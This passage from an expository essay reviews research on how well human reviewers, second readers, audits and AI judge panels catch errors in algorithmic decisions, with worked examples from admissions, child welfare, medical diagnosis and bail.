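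In the experiment, H and L are the two models' scores for the same applicant, and the average covers only applicants whose two scores differ. Officers see one score per applicant and decide once, so we can't observe both outcomes for the same person. But the displayed score is chosen at random, which makes applicants shown their higher score comparable to those shown their lower one. The difference between the two groups' admission rates therefore estimates the sensitivity.

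| Applicants | Number | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score | Difference, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model scored them higher | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | +0.29 (0.48) |
| Second model scored them higher | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | +0.56 (0.46) |
| All with different scores | 14,305 | 4.38% | 3.96% | +0.42 (0.33) |

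The overall estimate is less than half a percentage point and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval is

0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points

Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect of one percentage point would be a large relative change. Out of 1,000 applicants, the university would admit about 40 if officers saw the lower score. If they saw the higher one, the interval runs from 37 to 50. The top of that range would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter, and the central estimate would raise them by about a tenth. The experiment therefore rules out officers simply following the score, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants.

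Lee and colleagues checked whether low admission rates might be hiding an effect. Applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model had a better chance of getting in, but the average effect among them was again only about half a percentage point in size.

They also broke the results down by the size of the gap between the two scores. If officers were following the score, larger gaps should have larger effects. The published signs appear to be reversed for applicants whom the first model scored higher, but they can be corrected using the admission rates in the same table. With a gap of three deciles, about 4% of applicants got in when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. With a gap of five, more applicants got in when officers saw the lower score (11 of 232) than when they saw the higher one (1 of 230). Such small numbers and so many comparisons make it hard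 to tell chance from a real effect, but the effect does not grow steadily with the gap.

### Correcting the score or hardly using it

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the low sensitivity. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have taken it seriously but treated a difference of a decile or two as unimportant. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because every application had a score.

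Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the scores influenced decisions. But the models were built to predict admissions, so good predictions would track the actual admission rate even if nobody in the office looked at them.

The distinction matters to a university deciding whether to keep such a tool. An officer who ignores the score avoids its errors but gains nothing from it, while one who uses it as a rough guide could benefit without letting an arbitrary difference between models decide an application. Low sensitivity is consistent with either behavior, so it does not by itself show that human review is working well.

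The university also gave the score a modest role. Officers could use it to decide which applications to read first or to notice one they might otherwise have overlooked, but it did not automatically admit or reject anyone. If a university rejected everyone below a certain decile, the choice of model would decide the outcome for some applicants before an officer read their essays. Lee and colleagues also mention a similar result from a randomised trial, in which a pretrial risk score had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

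### A smaller racial gap at the hotline

Cheng and colleagues used the Allegheny data to ask whether staff reduced or widened racial differences in the tool's scores. They compared the real decisions with a hypothetical rule that would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more. The rule would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points.

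Soon afterwards, the county supplied better data, and the researchers repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, report these rates:

| Screen-in rate in the updated data | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical rule | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
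| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's contact with public agencies. A family that uses public clinics leaves more records with the county than one that pays for private therapists, and Black families in Allegheny County have more contact with public agencies on average. One caseworker wanted to screen out a referral with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have served no purpose. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the family's present situation. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome", but some staff consciously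 tried to allow for racial bias in who gets reported.

A smaller gap in screen-in rates does not prove that staff made better decisions than the tool would have. If children in one group are at greater risk, equal screen-in rates would mean missing more of them. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy, counting a decision to investigate as right if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. In the original data, the hypothetical rule was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the updated data, the rule was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

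The measure of accuracy has two problems. An investigation can lead to a child's removal, so the decision affects the outcome used to test it. Staff also told the researchers that they were trying to find out whether a child was safe now, for example whether there was food in the fridge, not to predict removals or repeat reports.

Another objection is that nobody planned to use the hypothetical rule. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the exercise "purely theoretical". Two of these three researchers helped to develop the tool. The cut-off of 15 also produced one of the largest gaps of any that Cheng and colleagues tried, though the gap for staff was smaller than the rule's at every cut-off. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the rule screen in the referrals with the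 highest displayed scores, up to the number that staff screened in. The rule would have screened in 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 points, compared with 9 points for staff.

It is also unclear whether staff were correcting the scores they saw. Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores, but for much of the period staff did not always see those scores on the screen. The gap was also nearly the same before the tool was introduced as afterwards, at least in the updated data. Staff may have continued to judge cases much as they had before.

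Using records from 2010 to 2020, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool itself narrowed the racial gap in screening by 3.3 percentage points, mainly among high-risk referrals. The gap had been 11 points before the tool's launch. Fogliato and colleagues found no such change over a shorter period. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere, also found that giving child-protection workers a risk score reduced racial differences in investigations, but among children with low scores. A score can help staff even if the tool alone would produce a larger racial gap than they do, because it may correct some of their judgements and not others. Freedom to override does not always narrow gaps. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which Kentucky judges overrode a bail recommendation more harshly for Black defendants.

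### Conditions that the two workplaces shared

Hotline staff had the caller's account and admissions officers had recommendation letters, neither of which the models had used. Both groups were experienced and could disagree with the score, although disagreeing with a mandatory flag required a supervisor's approval. The score was one of many pieces of information they had.

Neither study shows which of these conditions mattered, because researchers did not vary them. Hotline staff had the original records, experience from before the tool and a colleague's recommendation made without the score, and they might have done just as well or much worse without any one of these. Requiring a supervisor's approval could help by adding a second judgement or do harm by discouraging workers from disagreeing. The harmful effect would fit the slight tendency to follow false flags. Even ample time, which De-Arteaga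 and colleagues consider potentially important, may not be necessary, since the admissions officers were dealing with a rising number of applications.

Experiments could separate some of these conditions without deliberately giving anyone a false score in a real case. An agency could use closed cases with known faults and randomly vary whether staff see the records or make a recommendation before they see the score. It could also compare staff who learned the job before the tool was introduced with those who learned it afterwards, though the first group would also have more experience.

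## Why human reviewers miss errors or add their own

Hotline staff and admissions officers could draw on evidence that the models had not used. Many reviewers have little such evidence, and others have it but still accept a wrong output. According to the EDPS, organisations wrongly assume that the people who oversee a system know what to do, are able to do it and have "fitting intentions". AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

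### Errors that the reviewer cannot see

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, report a trial in which an AI got worse while doctors were using it. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had scored 96% in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that they were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

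Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to answer first, and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this second approach a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people work through the evidence before they see the AI's answer.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Some participants judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last three blocks, participants with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people did unaided.

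In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy equals the catch rate. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation first corrected 65% of its errors. Those who judged first corrected 52%, which is about chance, and they must have abandoned many correct initial answers. The 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so judging first may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

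A little arithmetic makes the result less surprising. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of recordings, believes that the AI is right about 96%, and assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds in favour of the AI are

(0.96 × 0.25) : (0.04 × 0.75) = 0.24 : 0.03 = 8 : 1

A doctor who believes the AI is right 96% of the time should therefore switch to its answer. If the AI is really right only 60% of the time, the odds become 0.15 to 0.30, or two to one in favour of the doctor. Doctors who judge first form their own opinion, but an outdated accuracy figure removes their reason to keep it. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation. The doctors' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI.

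Half of the 40 recommendations were wrong, yet only six participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the last block, the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue, so it is hard to know how much of the final drop came from the wrong advice and how much from the mismatched pictures. Unlike a doctor on a ward, participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information.

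*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found in an experiment that cognitive forcing, such as asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, can reduce overreliance on AI. If an agency asks its reviewers to judge first, the benefit will probably depend on how sure they are of their own judgement and what the agency has told them about the tool.

Misleading AI predictions also worsened nurses' assessments in an experiment that the researchers describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both. Compared with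 working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were at their best and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages measure changes in nurses' concern, not their accuracy. Each change is expressed as a share of the gap between the average ratings that nurses gave emergency patients and other patients without AI. Suppose those averages are 7 and 3, a gap of 4 points. A 100% loss on an emergency patient lowers the rating from 7 to 3, so the nurse is no more worried about that patient than about a stable one. With a 120% loss, she is less worried. Losses are also larger than gains. If every prediction either improved ratings by 60% or worsened them by 110%, about 65% of predictions would have to improve ratings for the gains to offset the losses.

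The nurses handled some of these cases easily when they worked alone, so those case files contained what they needed to reject a bad prediction. The researchers think the prediction changed how the nurses interpreted the rest of the file. They don't think the nurses were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

Explaining an algorithm's output may not help reviewers notice its errors. In the nurse experiment, adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians given systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

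The form of an explanation may matter more than its presence. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with advice from a language model. Advice that set out its reasoning step by step helped most. Advice in the form of a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, made radiologists more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. This may be because radiologists can check each step of the reasoning against the scan, while a list of plausible conditions gives them less to check.

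### Following advice against the evidence

Reviewers who could find an error on their own may still defer to the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

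| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced radiologists were much more accurate than novices when the suggestion was wrong, but about as accurate when it was right. Even the most experienced misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Accuracy may have been lower on these mammograms partly because the images were harder, but that can hardly explain why novices did so much worse than experienced radiologists on the same images.

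Training in how to use AI critically does not remove the effect either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

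Graders who didn't know which doctors had received the errors scored the quality of the reasoning. Doctors given only sound advice averaged 84.9% and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Both groups had sound advice in three of the six cases. If the whole difference arose in the other three, the doctors with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of those cases.

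Zwaan and colleagues replied that this is the ordinary effect of bad information. A doctor who gets a wrong laboratory result will also make worse diagnoses, and few people would call that a bias towards laboratories. The objection is a good one, because the trial only compared wrong advice with right advice. It had no group without advice, which would have shown whether the errors made doctors less accurate than they would have been alone, and no group that received the same errors from a colleague. A doctor who follows wrong advice because it is the best evidence available has made a reasonable mistake. To show automation bias in the sense used here, an experiment has to show that the doctor had good enough evidence to reject the advice and followed it anyway. The distinction matters less for patients, who get the wrong diagnosis in either case, but it affects the remedy. Better advice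 would prevent the reasonable mistakes, while automation bias calls for a change in how doctors use advice.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, compared advice from a statistical model with advice from a person, though in a much simpler task. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American teenagers had done on a maths test from nine facts about each one, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants received a recommendation from either the model or another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. The researchers chose the recommendations so that the model's and the person's were almost identical for each teenager.

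People who were allowed to adjust the recommendation were just as likely to do so whether it came from the model or from a person. When they did, they moved the model's figure by an average of 10.5 percentile points and the person's by about 11.4, so they deferred only slightly more to the model. Most of their behaviour would have been the same with a human adviser, which supports Zwaan and colleagues.

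More worryingly, Sele and Chugunova found that participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentile points off, than the others (60% against 64%). When they did adjust one of the least accurate recommendations, they also changed it by less (9.6 points against 11.3). Overall, the option to adjust slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 points to 18.0.

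This looks like the opposite of what a safety check should do, but participants saw the same nine facts as the model. They couldn't have caught its worst errors, however sceptical they were, because a prediction is badly wrong when a teenager does much better or worse than others with the same profile, and nothing in the profile reveals that. Participants also never learned whether their predictions were right. The experiment is a better guide to offices where reviewers see only the model's inputs than to those where they can call someone for more information.

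The design of the reviewer's task can encourage agreement too. Prison officials in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether an inmate will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an interface with two buttons, one to confirm the program's assessment and one to modify it, so officials never record a judgement of their own. They agree with the program 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. This overall agreement rate doesn't prove blind deference, since most assessments may be low-risk and right. The rate for high-risk assessments alone would be more informative.

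One remedy is to give reviewers a separate warning about doubtful cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this on 72 doctors with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Each doctor diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. As nudges, half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red light rating the accuracy of each recommendation. The light was based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

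Doctors who received the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they all received both nudges, the trial doesn't show which one helped. I would guess that the light mattered more. The light is in effect a second check whose result the doctor sees.

Its success may also depend on where the errors came from. The researchers planted them, so the three other models were unlikely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one and show a green light when the doctor most needs a warning. Qazi and colleagues also averaged the scores over sound and flawed recommendations, so the 7.6 points combine any gain from catching errors with any loss from doubting good advice because of a wrong light.

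### Reviewers who bring their own preferences

A reviewer can introduce errors into decisions that the model got right, and these errors may fall on particular groups. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this by the European Commission's research centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public played applicants, adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well.

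A "generic" version of the AI used gender and nationality among its inputs, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the two versions, and earned more if the person they chose had done well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

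The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

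The advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their bias by nationality did not decrease. With the generic AI, they favoured men and also disadvantaged Italians.

People who mostly ignored the generic AI still passed on its bias. Frequent overrides protect applicants only if they occur in the cases where the advice is discriminatory. A reviewer who ignores advice at random nine times out of ten still passes on a tenth of its bias, and adds any bias of their own. In this experiment, the professionals' stated preferences for certain types of applicant affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

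The stakes were only a few euros, and a real employer would know much more about an applicant than six characteristics. The financial reward also gave participants a reason to follow the generic AI despite the warning. Some of the 13 professionals interviewed afterwards described a similar conflict at work. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals often put their company's interests before fairness and needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Policy Lab suggests showing them data on their own performance and possible biases.

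Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976 and later added bail recommendations. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* explains that the effects of predictions and recommendations are hard to separate because the two usually arrive together. Kentucky judges already had the predictions when the recommendations arrived, so their decisions provide real-world evidence that can help separate the two effects.

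Albright used this to test two theories. The first is that a recommendation matters only because it informs judges about risk, in which case adding one to a score they already have should change nothing. The second is that a recommendation also protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the decision followed the official advice. If judges care about this, lenient recommendations should lead to more lenient bail for low-risk defendants.

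The second theory fitted better. Albright reports that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail by 50%. This suggests that some apparent deference to algorithms is self-protection, which better information about a tool's accuracy would do little to change. If an employer punishes reviewers only for errors they make when overriding the tool, reviewers learn to agree with it.

Kentucky's judges still departed from the recommendations often. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, after risk assessment became mandatory. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the rate would have risen by 37 points. This is compatible with Albright's 50% because that figure is the relative increase in one kind of bail decision, not the change in the share of defendants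 released.

Judges were also more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The judges may sometimes have had relevant information that the score left out, so some of these overrides may have been justified. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff decisions showed a smaller racial gap than a rule based on the scores would have produced.

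### Rare errors and heavy workloads

People often miss things they rarely find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task similar to screening luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

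If similar rates applied to a reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs from a model, the results would be:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs | Errors that the reviewer misses | Errors that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 35 | 465 |
| 10% | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The better model still leads to fewer missed errors, but while the model's errors fall to a fiftieth of their original number, the errors that get past the reviewer fall only to about a twelfth. If an agency measured its reviewers' catch rate with the old model and assumed it would stay at 93%, it would expect less than one missed error with the new model but would get three.

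Part of the effect is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Another part is a change in how much evidence they require before they report a problem. This can be a sensible response. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should report an error when

P(evidence | output wrong) ÷ P(evidence | output right) > [P(output right) ÷ P(output wrong)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error]

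The left side measures how strongly the evidence in the file points to an error. If half of all outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the right side is 1, so the reviewer should report an error whenever the evidence favours one. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, the right side is 99, and the reviewer should let most suspicious files through. But if missing an error is also 99 times as serious as a false alarm, the right side returns to 1. Reviewers therefore need to know how serious a missed error is, and need an employer who doesn't penalise them for the many false alarms that come with a low threshold.

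Practice can help keep reviewers' threshold for flagging errors low. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. An agency could run similar sessions using closed cases that contain known errors.

Checking a benefit claim, where the error may be a date that conflicts with a letter on another page, is different from finding a tool in a picture, so the exact miss rates are unlikely to carry over. Still, experiments with AI advice may make reviewers look better than they are in ordinary work, because researchers include many errors to have enough to measure. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the recommendations that one group saw,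 and half of the recommendations in the heart-sound trial were wrong. A reviewer whose tool errs once in a hundred cases has much less reason to stay alert. On the other hand, reviewers in an office may be able to consult colleagues, and they know their decisions affect real people.

Workload limits how many errors a reviewer can catch, even one who never loses concentration. Suppose the only way to find a false job in a claimant's record is to phone the employer, which takes 15 minutes. A reviewer can make 28 calls in a seven-hour day. If 100 files arrive each day and nothing in them shows which ones need a call, he will find at most 28% of the false jobs on average. Real reviewers also have to read the files and do other work, so they would find fewer. In an editorial that AuntMinnieEurope quotes, Khera and colleagues warn that the time pressure many clinicians face is likely to worsen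 errors from automation bias.

### How much review gains or loses on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. They compared people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower (g = −0.23). The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary. If it were 10 percentage points, the combination would score 2.3 points lower than the better of the two.

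People working with AI still did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64). Suppose that reviewers are right 70% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and reviewers who use the model are right 82% of the time. Using the model raises the reviewers' accuracy by 12 points but leaves it 8 points below that of the model alone. A hospital that must have a doctor make the decision would therefore improve accuracy by giving the doctor the model, although letting the model decide alone, if that were allowed, would be more accurate still.

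The heart-sound trial shows that an organisation's choice of comparison can change whether oversight counts as successful. Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of success: people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than people alone. In the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time, participants did not do better than the AI alone. In the later blocks they did, because the AI had become so inaccurate, but they did worse than people alone.

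The average also combines two kinds of task with very different results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This pattern fits the break-even rule, under which review adds less as the model improves. Another possible explanation is that people who are good at a task are better at recognising wrong advice. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, summarised by Medical Economics, applies the same pattern to medicine and argues that AI alone does better than AI with a doctor wherever the AI is consistently better than the doctor.

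The average may not apply directly to a benefit office or a hospital. Experimenters can see from the results whether the human or the AI did better, but an agency has to choose beforehand and may choose wrongly. Picking the winner afterwards also favours it slightly, because chance will have inflated some of the winning scores. In many of these experiments, people saw the same information as the AI, so they had little to add. The average therefore doesn't measure what a reviewer contributes by phoning a claimant.

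People in experiments also often have no chance to learn when the AI fails. In *Fostering Human Learning Is Crucial for Boosting Human-AI Synergy*, published in December 2025, Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same body of research and found that most studies had not told participants after each case whether they were right. Studies that did had better results compared with the human or the AI alone, whichever performed better. Explanations seemed to help when people also received feedback, but studies that gave explanations without feedback had particularly poor results, possibly because people need feedback to learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong answers.

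The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that feedback caused the improvement. People don't always learn from feedback either. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants received it after every answer and still seldom revised their estimate of the AI. Outside the laboratory, feedback may be slow and incomplete.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays to assess, and varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

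The researchers identified two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. As an example of the second mistake, suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 4 before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with the disease, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then reports a finding that is also four times as likely in such patients. If the finding is independent of the shadow, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the AI has detected the same shadow, the probability should stay at 50%, but a radiologist who treats the finding as independent counts the shadow twice and arrives at 80%.

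Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide the work if radiologists kept making these mistakes. The best arrangement gave some cases to the AI alone and others to a radiologist alone, and rarely had a radiologist use the AI's prediction. A hospital that did this would need to know in advance which cases the AI handles well, and nobody would routinely check the cases the AI decided alone.

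## Other checks, and what happens when they are removed

Besides using a single reviewer, an agency can test its data, hire second readers, audit decisions and hear appeals. Each extra check is useful to the extent that it catches errors the others miss.

### How two checks combine

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, 10% × 10% = 1% of errors get past both. But if the second check misses half of the errors that the first one missed, 5% get past both. In general,

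P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

Suppose two checks each catch 90% of errors when tested separately. Out of 1,000 errors, the first check misses 100. If the second catches 90 of those, 10 errors survive, but if it catches only 50, then 50 survive. Separate tests can't distinguish these cases, so an agency would have to collect errors that the first check missed and count how many the second one catches.

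Two checks often miss the same errors because they use the same data, such as the false payroll entry in Ruth Adair's case. They can also miss the same errors because people or models trained on the same examples tend to find the same cases hard. A checker who sees the first answer may also agree with it, much as reviewers defer to a model. Hiding the first answer prevents that, but doesn't address shared data or training.

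Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If either of two independent checks can stop a payment, and each wrongly stops 5% of sound claims, together they wrongly stop almost 10%.

### When one AI model checks another

A second AI model costs far less than a second person, so many developers have one model judge another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some agreement above that level is expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but a checking model that chooses the same wrong answer still won't catch the error.

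Two models made more similar errors when they came from the same company. Their errors were also more similar when both were accurate, even if different companies had built them, so choosing two accurate models doesn't prevent shared errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own and so overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

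Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

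Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. More sophisticated ways of counting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

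Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on, so some of these "errors" are disputable. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

Using a different type of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev, and passing cases between the two types of judge helped little. The cause is uncertain. Both types may have learned the same patterns in training, or the human graders may have followed conventions that nobody wrote down for the models.

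### From incoming data to appeal

The checks in a pipeline catch different errors, partly because they come at different points.

Tests on incoming data can reject impossible values, compare fields that should agree, and compare a whole batch with earlier ones. In Allegheny County, a batch test might have exposed the fault that replaced family histories with zeros, because far too many families would have appeared to have no earlier reports. Once written, such tests take little effort per case, though staff have to investigate the alarms. They miss false values that are plausible, like Ruth's second job.

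A deferral rule sends a case to a person when the model's confidence is low. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the rule refers the 200 with the lowest confidence, which include 60 of the errors. A reviewer who corrects 70% of those 60 fixes 42. Of the 58 errors that remain, 40 were never referred because the model's confidence was too high. Referring 400 cases would double the reviewer's work, and errors would be less common among the additional cases if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

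A high risk of shared error can also trigger the rule. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a method for panels of AI judges that check facts without looking at sources. When the judges accept a claim but this risk is high, the method checks the claim against sources. This adds new evidence, which another vote would not.

A second reader can catch oversights and errors of judgement, but nearly doubles the labour. In Germany's programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists are in short supply, and they look at hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that even with two readers, German screening detected only about 70% of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016. Some of the missed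 cancers were probably too small to see, and a third person reading the same image would miss them too.

Supervisor approval is best at catching unusual decisions and departures from policy, which an experienced person may recognise at once. It takes up senior staff time and delays the decision. It often fails because the supervisor reads a file that the caseworker prepared, with their recommendation on top. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that routine approval provides no oversight.

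Random audits of unflagged cases can find incorrect claims that the model let through. In the earlier example with 10,000 claims, the old model left 8,650 unflagged, 100 of them incorrect. An audit of 300 would find three or four on average. This is an inefficient way to recover money, but no other routine check estimates how much the model misses. Small audits can also be falsely reassuring, because if 1% of unflagged claims are incorrect, an audit of 300 has about a 5% chance of finding none. And if the auditor reads only the records that the model used, the audit won't catch errors in those records.

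Auditors also need to know that their findings lead to changes. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking logged conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections mattered. A redesigned screen let them choose which conversations to read. This made the task more interesting, but they were still unsure of their impact. The lecturer had used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

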